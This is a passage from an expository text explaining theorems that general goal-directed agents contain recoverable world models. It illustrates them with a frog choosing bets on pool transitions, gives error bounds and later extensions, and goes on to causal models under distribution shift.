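The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that maps a history and a stated goal to an action. The theorem covers agents that never choose at random. An agent's failure rate, δ, is its largest proportional shortfall against the best achievable chance of success, so for every goal up to depth n,

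P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy succeeds).

If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. If a goal is so hard that the best policy succeeds only 1% of the time, the agent needs to succeed only 0.9% of the time.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a frog can follow instructions. When it jumps left from a middling pool, it lands in fresh water with probability P = 0.3. An observer doesn't know P and wants to find it by asking the frog what it would do.

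The observer sets the frog a goal with two alternatives. The frog commits to one with its first move, then must jump left from the middling pool ten times. If it first moved left, it succeeds if at most r of those ten jumps end in fresh water; if it first moved right, it succeeds if more than r do.

The frog can always return to the middling pool eventually, so its success depends only on how the ten jumps turn out. The number of jumps that end in fresh water follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in repeated independent tries.

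| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better starting move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Left |

As the observer raises r, "at most r" becomes more likely and "more than r" becomes less likely. A frog that always picks the more likely alternative will move right first when r is 0, 1 or 2, and left first when r is 3 or more. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the frog switches at the first r for which "at most r" has a probability of at least one half, which is the median of the distribution.

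The average number of successes in N tries is NP, and the median of a binomial distribution is always within 1 of its average. Dividing the switching point by N therefore gives an estimate within 1/N of P. Here the estimate is 3/10, which happens to equal P. The frog would have switched at the same point with P = 0.34, so ten tries are too few to distinguish 0.30 from 0.34. With a hundred tries, the error is at most 0.01.

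Richens and colleagues also have to show that no policy could beat the probabilities in the table. They imagine giving the agent an extra action that takes it directly back to the middling pool. An extra action cannot lower the best achievable chance of success, and with this one the best chance is exactly the binomial probability. An agent without it can do equally well by taking likely steps towards the pool and trying again whenever it goes off course, so the binomial probability is also the best achievable in the original environment.

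The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole transition function. Each try adds two sub-goals, one for jumping from the right pool and one for the outcome. The starting move adds one more, so a goal with N tries has depth n = 2N + 1.

Although the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, the proof uses only about N goals for each transition. These goals satisfy the third premise of the argument from flexible goals by design, because the best chance of success at each one depends only on a single transition probability. An agent could have millions of other goals and no reason to learn that probability.

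These goals, which Richens and colleagues call simple, combine many sequences of outcomes. "At most three successes in ten" covers 176 sequences, and "more than three" covers the other 848. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later showed that goals with only two sequences each are enough.

### How failures blur the estimate

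A frog that sometimes chooses badly may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of δ, it can pick the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. At a failure rate of 0.1, the frog in the table must still switch at the right point. The closest case is r = 2, where "at most 2" has a probability of 0.38 but would need about 0.56 for the frog to be able to pick it. At a failure rate of 0.5, the frog can switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the observer's estimate may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. At 0.9, the range widens to 0.1 to 0.5.

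In general, if X is the number of successes and r\* the switching point, the agent's choices on either side of the switch imply that

P(X ≤ r\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ r\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

When δ is 0, the right-hand side is 1/2, so r\* is a median. When δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 1/11, so the switch can be well away from the middle, but at least 9% of the probability must still lie at or beyond it.

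A standard inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how far out that can be. For any distribution, the probability of a value at least t standard deviations above the mean is no more than 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. Combining the two conditions puts r\* within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)). Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's bound,

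|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P̂ is the estimate.

For P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.068 at a goal depth of 101 and about 0.022 at a depth of 1,001. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the maximum error.

Raising the failure rate to 0.9 at a depth of 101 increases the permitted error to 0.205, which is nearly useless for a probability of 0.3. At the same failure rate and a depth of 1,001, the permitted error falls to 0.065. This is slightly less than the error permitted for the agent with the low failure rate, even though this agent is allowed to succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, because its goals are ten times as deep. Depth helps because the proportion of successes in many tries is almost always close to P. If the frog bets on a number of successes far from the average, it will almost never succeed,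 so it will fail to meet even a very lenient standard.

The bound overestimates the error for very good agents. Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n. For a perfect agent, only the second term remains, which matches the frog example, where the estimate was within 1/N.

### Rare events

For P = 0.001, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.0047, nearly five times P. A transition this rare has a 95% chance of never happening in 50 tries. The frog therefore immediately bets on "at most 0", as it would if the transition were impossible, and the observer's estimate is 0. Even a perfect frog would not choose differently until it had 693 tries, which requires a goal depth of 1,387.

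Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need only a sparse model covering the more common transitions. This is true of an agent that is competent at the goals the proof uses. It is less clear for an agent that meets the standard on every goal, because the standard compares the agent's chance of success with the best achievable chance. Suppose the frog must choose at the start between attempting a transition with a probability of 0.001 and attempting an impossible one. If it chooses the impossible one, its failure rate is 1. To stay below 1 on all such goals, it would have to know which rare events can happen, even though the goals have a depth of only 3. The bound therefore shows how much one set of questions can reveal about the agent's model, but the agent may have to know more than that.

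Certain and impossible transitions are easier to estimate. If a jump always lands in fresh water, "at most r" has no chance of success for any r below N, so even a very unreliable agent must choose "more than r" each time. The bound is therefore zero when P is 0 or 1.

### Agents that look one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the bound is infinite. This might only reflect a weakness of the method, so Richens and colleagues separately consider myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent need not have a world model.

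Suppose jumping left lands the frog in fresh water with probability 0.9 and jumping right does so with probability 0.2. The frog should jump left if its goal is to reach fresh water on its next jump, and right if its goal is to land anywhere else. These choices would also be best if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01, so the frog only needs to know which jump is more likely to reach fresh water.

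The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every possible list of choices is therefore optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees only a myopic agent's choices can never rule out this kind of environment, and so can't narrow the range of any transition probability. The observer can still learn from the choices how actions rank, for example that going left is at least as likely to reach fresh water as going right, but this is far less information than a transition function contains.

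Longer goals reveal more because repeating a step allows a goal to set a probability threshold. A goal of "more than three in ten" makes the frog compare a probability with roughly 0.3, and changing the numbers changes the threshold. In the earlier memory example, the gains and losses from laying eggs set a threshold of 0.75. The goals in this theorem have no payoffs, only success or failure, so a single step can't set such a threshold.

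*General agents need world models*, a summary of the same work for general readers, claims that "there is no capability without understanding." The result about myopic agents contradicts this as a general statement, because an agent can be perfect at every immediate goal without knowing how likely its actions are to succeed.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with 10 agents for each amount. They then had the agents choose between goals of different depths and reconstructed the transition probabilities from those choices.

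The simplified goals let the agent choose between one run of successes and one run of failures. For a transition with probability P, a run of k successes has probability Pᵏ and a run of m failures has probability (1 − P)ᵐ. The agent switches its choice at lengths where the two probabilities are about equal, so solving Pᵏ = (1 − P)ᵐ at those lengths gives an estimate of P.

For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. The researchers also measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average shortfall was at most 0.04. The error was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of that depth, as in the theorem's bound.

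The procedure worked on these agents even though the theorem did not apply to them. Each agent failed completely at some goals of every depth tested. The theorem's bound depends on the worst shortfall, so at a failure rate of 1 it allows any error.

For example, suppose P is 0.3 but the agent believes it is 0.32. Offered a run of 95 successes or a run of 300 failures, it will choose the successes because it believes they are more likely. The failures are really about 1,600 times as likely, so its shortfall is over 99.9%. But as the observer makes the run of successes longer, the agent switches to the failures at 102, and solving the equation gives an estimate of 0.32, which is off by only 0.02. Neither run has a realistic chance of happening, since 300 failures in a row have a probability of less than 1 in 10⁴⁶. With such long goals, a small error in belief can produce a very large proportional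 shortfall, so the worst case is a poor measure of what the agent knows.

Deeper questions also helped little beyond a depth of 100. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.032 at 100, but was still 0.031 at 600. These agents had tried each combination of state and action about 100 times on average, and a probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, so the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned.

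The agents in this experiment were designed to build an explicit world model from experience and use it to plan their answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether varied goals lead an agent to form one. It shows that someone can recover an agent's model from its choices alone, if the agent has one. Letcher and colleagues came closer to testing the larger claim with agents that learned value estimates instead of an explicit model. They recovered accurate dynamics from agents controlling the two-jointed arm, navigating a maze with random outcomes, and driving a weak car up a hill.

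### True dynamics and subjective beliefs

Inferring what an agent thinks from its choices is an old idea in decision theory. The best-known result is Leonard Savage's representation theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics*. As *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) explains, Savage starts with possible states of the world, possible consequences, and acts that assign a consequence to each state. An idealised agent ranks all the acts. If its preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, they determine a probability distribution over the states and a utility, or degree of desirability, for each consequence. The agent acts as though maximising expected utility.

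For example, a frog might rather get a worm if its next jump lands in fresh water than if a fair coin lands heads. This suggests that it considers fresh water more likely than not. By replacing the coin with events of other probabilities, one might find that the frog treats the chance of fresh water as 0.8. If the real chance is 0.3, Savage's theorem still gives 0.8, because its axioms require only that the frog's preferences be consistent with each other.

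Philosophers also disagree about whether these probabilities are what the agent believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, an agent could satisfy the axioms even if its preferences had little to do with its actual beliefs, but belief is the best explanation of preferences that do satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems cannot show what degrees of belief are.

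Richens and colleagues avoid this dispute by assuming success instead of rationality. Their agent may have strange or inconsistent preferences over most acts, as long as it achieves its goals almost as often as any agent could. Since success depends on the real environment, the agent's choices must reflect the real probabilities. They note that one can attribute some world model and utility function even to an agent that acts entirely at random. We may therefore learn little about what an agent has learned from a model fitted to its behavior.

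Another version of the theorem recovers the agent's beliefs. If the agent does well by the standards of its own world model, accurate or not, the same procedure returns that model with the same bound on the error. This version assumes that the agent has a world model, but it requires much less consistency than Savage does. In the earlier example, the procedure returned the agent's 0.32 rather than the true 0.3.

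An observer cannot tell from the agent's answers alone which version applies. A frog that wrongly believed every jump had a 0.8 chance of reaching fresh water would give the same answers as a successful frog in an environment where the chance really was 0.8. To know that the recovered model describes the world, the observer also needs evidence that the agent succeeds there.

### Brooks and intelligence without representation

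The theorem seems to conflict with an influential view in robotics. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) rejected designs in which perception builds an internal picture of the world and passes it to the rest of the system. Brooks built robots from many independent parts that worked in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. These robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. He held that the world is its own best model, a phrase that Richens and colleagues quote.

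Brooks objected to the assumption in traditional AI research that a robot needs an objective model of the world, in which each thing has a counterpart that the robot tracks over time. He did not object to every kind of internal state. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares his paper's title, quotes his later remark that critics often took him to want no representation at all.

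The theorem doesn't refute that objection, because it places no requirements on how an agent works inside. It could apply to a robot made entirely of simple reactions. If the robot handled the whole range of goals well, an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from its choices, even if no component of the robot stored any of them. The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot with a few fixed tasks. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) likewise points out that the policy of an agent that is optimal for a single reward does not contain full information about its environment.

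The theorem counts against the idea that a general agent can always consult the world instead of knowing about it. A frog can look around to see which pool it is in, but not to find out how often a jump to the left ends in fresh water. It must choose between "at most three" and "more than three" before the first of the ten jumps. It could practise beforehand, but it would then be learning the information that it has according to the theorem.

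Richens and colleagues conclude that model-free methods, which train an agent to act without giving it an explicit model, do not avoid the difficulty of learning a world model. Their theorem supports this for agents that meet its conditions, since those agents must still learn the information a world model contains. The researchers also see this conclusion as a reason to favour agents with explicit models. The theorem supports that only weakly, because training an agent on many goals might still be the easiest way for it to learn the information.

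## How far the world-model theorem reaches

Richens and colleagues assume an agent that never chooses at random, always knows which state it is in, and stays within one failure rate on every goal up to some depth. Few real agents meet these conditions. Animals and trained networks often vary their choices, miss information about their surroundings, and handle some tasks well and others badly. Later work relaxes the conditions one at a time.

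### Agents that choose at random

In the earlier example, the frog had to bet on whether at most r or more than r of its ten jumps would end in fresh water. If it tosses a coin to decide, it succeeds half the time whatever r is, because the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1. No policy can do better than always succeeding, so the frog's failure rate is never above 1/2. It would do equally well in any environment, so we can't learn anything about the jumps from its choices.

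Cifuentes proves that an observer can still recover the transition function from a randomising agent if its failure rate is below 1/2. The observer has to know how often the agent picks each alternative, and looks for the r at which "at most r" becomes the more frequent choice. With a failure rate of δ, the agent must favour the likelier alternative whenever its probability exceeds

1/2 + δ / (2(1 − δ)).

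At a failure rate of 0.2, this threshold is 0.625. If each jump has a 0.3 chance of reaching fresh water, "more than 2" has a probability of about 0.617, so the frog may slightly favour "at most 2" and switch too early. A frog that never randomised but had the same failure rate would have to choose correctly.

The error bound is correspondingly worse. With N tries, it is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

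For P = 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, this gives 0.113, compared with 0.068 for an agent that never randomises. L grows without limit as the failure rate approaches 1/2.

Cifuentes compares this with tests for prime numbers, where a randomised method requires less mathematical insight than the best deterministic one. But the randomised test is almost always right, whereas randomising never improves the frog's chances on these bets. It only lets an agent perform at a mediocre level without knowing which alternative is likelier.

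The limit of 1/2 comes from offering the agent two alternatives. With ten incompatible alternatives, a frog that picked one at random might succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. Agents with failure rates above 1/2 might therefore reveal something about their environment, though Cifuentes does not prove this.

### Goals with only two sequences

Cifuentes also proves how accurate the recovered model must be when each goal offers only one run of successes or one run of failures, as in the experiments by Richens and colleagues.

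Suppose the observer lets the frog choose between r jumps in a row that all reach fresh water and ten in a row that all miss it. Ten misses in a row have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Two successes in a row have a probability of 0.09 and three have a probability of 0.027, so a perfect frog chooses the successes when r is 2 and the misses when r is 3. Only values of P between about 0.245 and 0.302 are consistent with both choices.

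With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, even for an imperfect agent, as long as its failure rate is below 1/2. The original bound for imperfect agents shrinks only as 1/√n. But for P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the explicit bound in Cifuentes's proof becomes smaller than the original bound only at goal depths in the tens of thousands.

More usefully, the agent needs to be competent at fewer goals. It only has to handle choices between two definite sequences, so the theorem applies to less general agents than the original version did.

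### Agents that cannot see the state

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the true state of the world, which the two sides in the debate over perception dispute. Cifuentes drops this assumption. In his extension, each state produces observations with certain probabilities, and the agent sees only those observations. He proves that the observer can still recover the transition function with the same error bound as for randomising agents. This holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

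A frog that can't tell any pool from any other can still reveal how the pools are connected, because of the goals it is given. The frog must jump left from the middling pool ten times, with no time limit. If it wanders at random, it will eventually make those ten jumps without knowing it, and each has a 0.3 chance of reaching fresh water. No policy can improve on that, so random wandering is optimal. Only the opening bet matters, and a frog that always bets well must choose as if it knew the probability.

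A blind frog could not have learned this probability from its own experience, but natural selection could have supplied it, since frogs that bet badly would leave fewer offspring. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, and it applies regardless of how the agent came to succeed.

The result also requires that there be no penalty for delay. If the frog had to hurry, wandering would no longer be optimal, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might fail.

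It matters even more that the goals concern hidden states. A frog's goal of reaching fresh water depends on the water, but a goal of reaching a green-looking pool depends only on what the frog sees. If every pool looks the same, every goal about appearances is either certain to be met or impossible, and a frog can be perfect at all of them without knowing how the pools are connected. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases. But whenever two environments produce the same observations with the same probabilities for every course of action, the same policy is optimal in both for every goal about observations, so the agent's choices can't show which environment it is in.

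This limits how far the theorem supports the argument that perception reveals reality. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A user may have thousands of goals about icons, such as moving a file to the bin or opening it in another window. To achieve them all, the user needs an accurate model of how icons respond to the mouse, but not of the transistors. A frog whose goals all concerned how pools look would likewise need to know how one appearance follows another. If its percepts grouped pools by payoff, it would have an accurate model of its own interface.

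Such a frog could ignore only the hidden differences that never affect what it sees. If two pools look alike but the same jump leads to a different colour from each, the frog must remember which pool it is in, like the delivery robot at the junction.

A defender of accurate perception could reasonably argue for using the version of the theorem with hidden states, because an animal's real goals concern the world rather than appearances. For example, whether its eggs hatch depends on the salt in the water. But that version also covers the blind frog, so it constrains the animal's choices without requiring its percepts to be accurate.

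### Uneven competence

The failure rate describes the worst case, so one weak spot raises it for the whole agent. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent can keep to a single rate across all goals. They instead consider agents that are good at particular parts of an environment, such as the few steps that a task like ordering from a website depends on.

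Lu and colleagues start with a deterministic Markovian policy, meaning one whose action is fully determined by the present state and the goal. Suppose its chance of achieving some goal is a proportion γ below the best possible. If the goal is instead to do the same thing N times, returning to the start each time, its chance of success is at most (1 − γ)ᴺ times the best possible. With a shortfall of 5%, this factor is below a half after 14 repetitions and below a tenth after 45. They conclude that if such a policy is not optimal, it exceeds any fixed failure rate below 1 once the goals are deep enough.

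Their proof assumes that the agent acts on the long goal just as it did on the short one, although a goal-conditioned policy may treat them differently. The result also depends heavily on the restriction to agents without memory. A frog with no memory does the same thing every time it is in the middling pool, so it cannot follow an instruction to jump left from there and later jump right. It fails completely at this goal of depth 2, however well it knows its surroundings. The agents in the original theorem can use their history, so the result doesn't apply to them.

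The conclusion probably holds for them anyway, because the original theorem implies that at any fixed failure rate below 1, the permitted error goes to zero as the goals get deeper. If an agent kept to that rate at every depth, its choices would have to determine every probability exactly. An agent that learned a probability such as 0.3 from a limited number of tries will almost always be slightly wrong, so it must exceed that rate at some depth.

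The agent that mistook a probability of 0.3 for 0.32 might be almost perfect at any goal a frog would have. But its failure rate is already above 0.9 at a goal depth of only 109, where it prefers a run of 18 successes to a run of 54 failures.

Richens and colleagues write that an agent must have a highly accurate world model to achieve long-horizon goals even with a failure rate close to 1. This is correct as a conditional statement, but it sounds as though an agent that fails nine tasks out of ten must understand its environment, which the theorem does not show. For a failure rate of 0.9, the theorem assumes that the agent reaches at least a tenth of the best possible chance of success on every goal, including the most improbable ones. That premise is nearly as demanding as the conclusion, because few agents with an imperfect model could meet it.

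### Guarantees for single transitions

Lu and colleagues replace the uniform standard with a separate one for each transition. Their goals are like those in the original proof, but the agent chooses between "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1 successes" in N tries. Getting r + 1 successes is likelier when the transition's probability, P, is above (r + 1)/(N + 1). If N is 10 and P is 0.3, then as r increases from 0, a perfect frog first prefers r successes at r = 3, which places P between 3/11 and 4/11. The observer takes the midpoint, 0.318, as the estimate.

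For failure rates below 1/2 on these goals, the error is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 tries, the new error bound is 0.039, compared with 0.068 from the original theorem. But the second term does not shrink with more tries. Near the average, "exactly r" and "exactly r + 1" are almost equally likely, so a frog that is allowed small losses can choose either. In this example, the new bound never falls below 0.026, and beyond a goal depth of about 570 the original theorem gives the better guarantee. At a failure rate of 0.4, the second term alone is 0.42, which makes the bound useless. The new bound is therefore an improvement for very good agents at moderate depths, but it does not support the claim about high failure rates.

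Lu and colleagues decide which transitions qualify with an algorithm that takes the true transition probability as an input. It certifies a transition if that probability is consistent with the agent's choices at the required failure rate. The researchers argue that a simulator or recorded data can often supply the probability, and that only the certification needs it, since the estimate comes from the agent's choices alone. But anyone who has both the true probability and the estimate can find the error by subtracting one from the other. The algorithm can confirm that an agent's choices fit known dynamics, but it can't reveal unknown ones.

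The original procedure works without knowledge of the true environment, but only because it assumes the agent is competent. Checking that an agent meets a given failure rate requires knowing how well the best policy would do, which usually requires knowing the environment.

In one experiment, Lu and colleagues tested an agent that had an incomplete model of a 625-position maze. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent regularly fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This shows that an agent can do well at a long task while its model is poor elsewhere. The experiment is weaker evidence for the certification method, because the algorithm had used the true probabilities to find where the agent's model was good.

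They also examine what an observer can infer from an agent that does badly. Suppose its shortfall is greater than γ on every goal in some set, and an observer looks for an imaginary environment in which the same behaviour would keep to a failure rate of δ. If the goals take at most n steps and the best policy succeeds with probability B, this environment must differ from the real one. For at least one action in one state, it must move more than

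(γ − δ)B / ((2 − δ)n)

of the probability from some outcomes to others. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, B = 1 and ten steps, that is about 0.02. An observer who assumed that a failing agent was competent would thus recover a false picture of the environment. The agent might hold the same false picture, or it might have an accurate one and plan badly. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about transitions that fail certification.

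### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues say that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The blog post *No World Model, No General AI* goes further, calling the result "a fundamental law governing all general agents."

An observer can calculate the transition probabilities from an agent's answers even if the agent doesn't store them in a form it could use for anything else. An agent that did store them might still not consult them when it acts.

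One frog could remember the number 0.3 and work out the odds of each bet when it hears the goal. Another could have a long table listing the right opening move for every goal up to a certain depth. The two frogs behave identically on those goals, so they have the same policy and, according to the theorem, contain the same world model.

There is a good case for calling this a model even in the second frog. The observer's procedure is the same for every agent and uses only the agent's answers, so the information must come from the agent. Researchers who train a decoder to read a network's internal activity can't always be sure of this, because the decoder may have done some of the learning. The table is also closer to a list of probabilities than it seems. For bets on fifty tries, the answers about each transition are determined by the one value of r at which the frog switches. With eleven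 states and three actions, 363 of these switching points would give the whole transition function, rounded to about the nearest fiftieth.

The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no real agent could store a separate answer for each. It would have to work out the answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but it depends on limited memory, and the theorem does not assume that memory is limited.

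On the other hand, information that only an outsider can extract may be of no use to the agent. Euclid's axioms contain every theorem of his geometry in much the same sense, yet someone who has memorised the axioms may not be able to prove any of the theorems. Suppose the second frog gets a new kind of goal, such as spending as much time as possible in fresh water. Its table contains enough information to work out what to do, but the frog cannot do the calculation. A model in the ordinary sense is something its owner can apply to new questions.

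An agent's world model can also be more accurate than its choices suggest. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good world model may plan badly and exceed the permitted failure rate, in which case their procedure is no longer guaranteed to recover the model from the agent's choices. Examining the agent's internal states might still reveal it.

The theorem therefore supports "world model" as a description of the information in a general agent's policy, but not of how the agent works. One could tell the two frogs apart by changing the environment. If jumps to the left began to reach fresh water half the time, the first frog could replace 0.3 with 0.5, and all its bets would change accordingly. The second would have to relearn its answers goal by goal. The theorem cannot distinguish between them because it assumes that the transition probabilities never change.

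## What agents must know when their surroundings change

A frog with a new goal can keep using the transition probabilities it already knows. If the pools change, some of those probabilities will be wrong, and the frog has to work out which. Richens and colleagues call coping with new goals "task generalisation" and coping with new environments "domain generalisation". They argue that new environments require more knowledge, because an agent must know what causes what.

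### Seeing and intervening

Suppose that 100 undisturbed pools contain salt and algae in these combinations:

| | Algae | No algae |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 48 | 12 |
| Salty | 12 | 28 |

Eighty percent of the pools with algae are fresh, compared with 30% of those without. A frog that can see algae but can't taste the salt until it drinks should therefore drink only from pools with algae.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Here the arrow could run from salt to algae, because salt kills algae, or from algae to salt, because algae somehow control the salinity. A causal model adds the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. In the model where salt kills algae, 60% of pools are fresh, and algae grow in 80% of fresh pools and 30% of salty ones. In the model where algae control the salinity, 60% of pools have algae, and 80%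 of pools with algae and 30% of pools without algae are fresh. Both models produce exactly the table above.

Now a farmer removes all the algae. An outside change like this is an intervention, written do(no algae). To predict its effects, one deletes any arrows into the changed variable, fixes its value, and leaves the model's other probabilities unchanged. The same table fits either direction of the arrow between salinity and algae, but the frog's best choice depends on which is correct. If salt kills algae, 60% of the pools are still fresh, so the frog should start drinking from pools without algae. If algae control the salinity, only 30% are now fresh, so the frog should stay away.

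### What new goals leave out

Richens and colleagues separate the two abilities with an example where one variable influences another within a single time step. An agent can plan for any goal using the transition function, but that function is almost always consistent with either variable influencing the other.

For example, suppose that each jump takes the frog to a pool drawn at random from the table. Its goal might be to find three fresh pools in a row, or to eventually reach a salty one with algae. The best chance of success at any such goal depends only on the four numbers in the table. A frog that believes salt kills algae and one that believes algae control the salinity can both have that best chance at every such goal and make the same choices until the farmer removes the algae.

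The example depends partly on how one describes the environment. If salt took a day to kill algae and each time step were an hour, one could usually infer the direction of causation from the order of events. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge a general agent needs.

### Recovering causes from decisions

The theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* concerns an agent that makes a single decision, possibly after observing some of the variables. Its payoff depends on the decision and the environment. Local interventions may change the environment, each altering a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, an intervention might set the salinity to a fixed value, raise it by a fixed amount, or swap fresh and salty. A mixture of interventions chooses among several at random, with stated probabilities. Richens and Everitt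 avoid more complicated changes because such changes could presuppose part of the graph. For instance, an intervention can't make salinity depend on algae if algae already depend on salinity, because these graphs have no loops.

The agent is a rule that assigns a policy to each shift, so it knows what has changed. Its regret is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment. The theorem requires a regret of at most δ under every mixture of local interventions:

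E[payoff of the agent] ≥ E[payoff of the best policy] − δ.

An observer who knows the payoff function and the list of variables can then recover an approximate causal model from the agent's policies. The model covers every variable that influences the payoff, including cues that affect it only through the agent's decision. The model is exact for a perfect agent, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

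Suppose the frog gains 1 for drinking fresh water or leaving salty water, and 0 otherwise. Someone flushes each pool with fresh water with probability q and fills it with salty water otherwise. The frog knows q, but not what happened to the pool in front of it. As q rises from 0 to 1, a perfect frog switches from leaving to drinking.

If algae control the salinity, the flushing overrides their effect, so their presence no longer indicates how salty the water is, and the frog switches at q = 0.5 whether or not it sees them. If instead salt kills algae, their presence is still a sign of fresh water, so a frog that sees algae starts drinking at about q = 0.27, while one that sees none waits until about 0.78.

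The observer can also recover the probabilities. At the first switch, which is exactly 3/11,

q × P(algae | fresh) = (1 − q) × P(algae | salty),

so algae are 8/3 times as likely in fresh water as in salty water. The switch at 7/9 shows that a lack of algae is 2/7 times as likely in fresh water. Only the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 satisfy both conditions.

The general proof mixes any shift of interest with an intervention that fixes the variables at values for which a different decision is best. With two possible decisions, let Δ be the advantage of the original decision under the shift, and Δ′ its advantage, now negative, under the fixed values. The agent switches when

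qΔ + (1 − q)Δ′ = 0,

where q is the probability of the shift. The observer knows Δ′ from the payoff function and can solve for Δ. For example, if a shift leaves 70% of pools fresh and the frog can't see any cues, drinking has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In a pool filled with brine its advantage is −1, so the frog switches at q = 5/7.

The observer then works backwards from the payoff. Suppose the observer already knows that a pool is fresh 90% of the time when a stream flows into it and 10% of the time when none does. If the frog's choices imply that 74% of pools are fresh when a dam is open, the stream must flow 80% of the time under that condition, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Fixing the other variables ensures that the dam can affect the salt only through the stream.

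The result is less precise if the frog is imperfect. In the example with 70% fresh pools, a frog with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch at any q between about 0.64 and 0.79, so the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 64% to 78%. The recovered graph might then omit a cause that changed the share of fresh pools only from 70% to 68%.

The theorem also excludes tasks in which the same policy is best whatever the environment's probabilities are, because the agent then has no reason to know those probabilities. It holds for "almost all" of the remaining environments, meaning that the exceptions would have zero probability if one drew the numbers that define an environment at random from a smooth distribution. One exception is an environment with a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. Another is an environment in which effects cancel exactly. Such cancellations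 may be more common in nature than in random draws, because bodies often counteract disturbances.

### One goal in many environments

The frog in this proof has only one goal, so the theorem is a separate argument from the one about flexible goals. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under any of these shifts, for any payoff that depends on the modelled variables. A frog that copes with every change while pursuing one goal therefore has information it could use to pursue many other goals.

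Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems and conclude that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation. Their example shows that an agent can succeed at every goal without knowing the direction of causation. But the 2024 theorem covers only variables that influence the payoff. A frog with many goals in unchanging surroundings might have to know where larvae live, while a frog whose only goal is to drink fresh water could cope with every change to the pools without knowing this, unless larvae affected the water or helped it find fresh pools.

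The two theorems also describe different kinds of task, so neither shows that an agent able to cope with change must know the whole transition function. A safer conclusion is that pursuing many different goals requires broad knowledge of what is likely to follow each action, while coping with change requires knowledge of causes, but only those that matter to the agent's goals.

### Actions that change the surroundings

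The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that in turn affects the payoff. This holds for a program that labels images or a frog deciding whether to drink, but not for a frog deciding where to jump or for most robots. Richens and Everitt made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and they expected that it could be dropped.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) reports a proof that covers mediation, in which a decision affects the payoff through the environment. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of a program that controls a garden sprinkler. The program knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can wet the grass. It receives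 a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using water.

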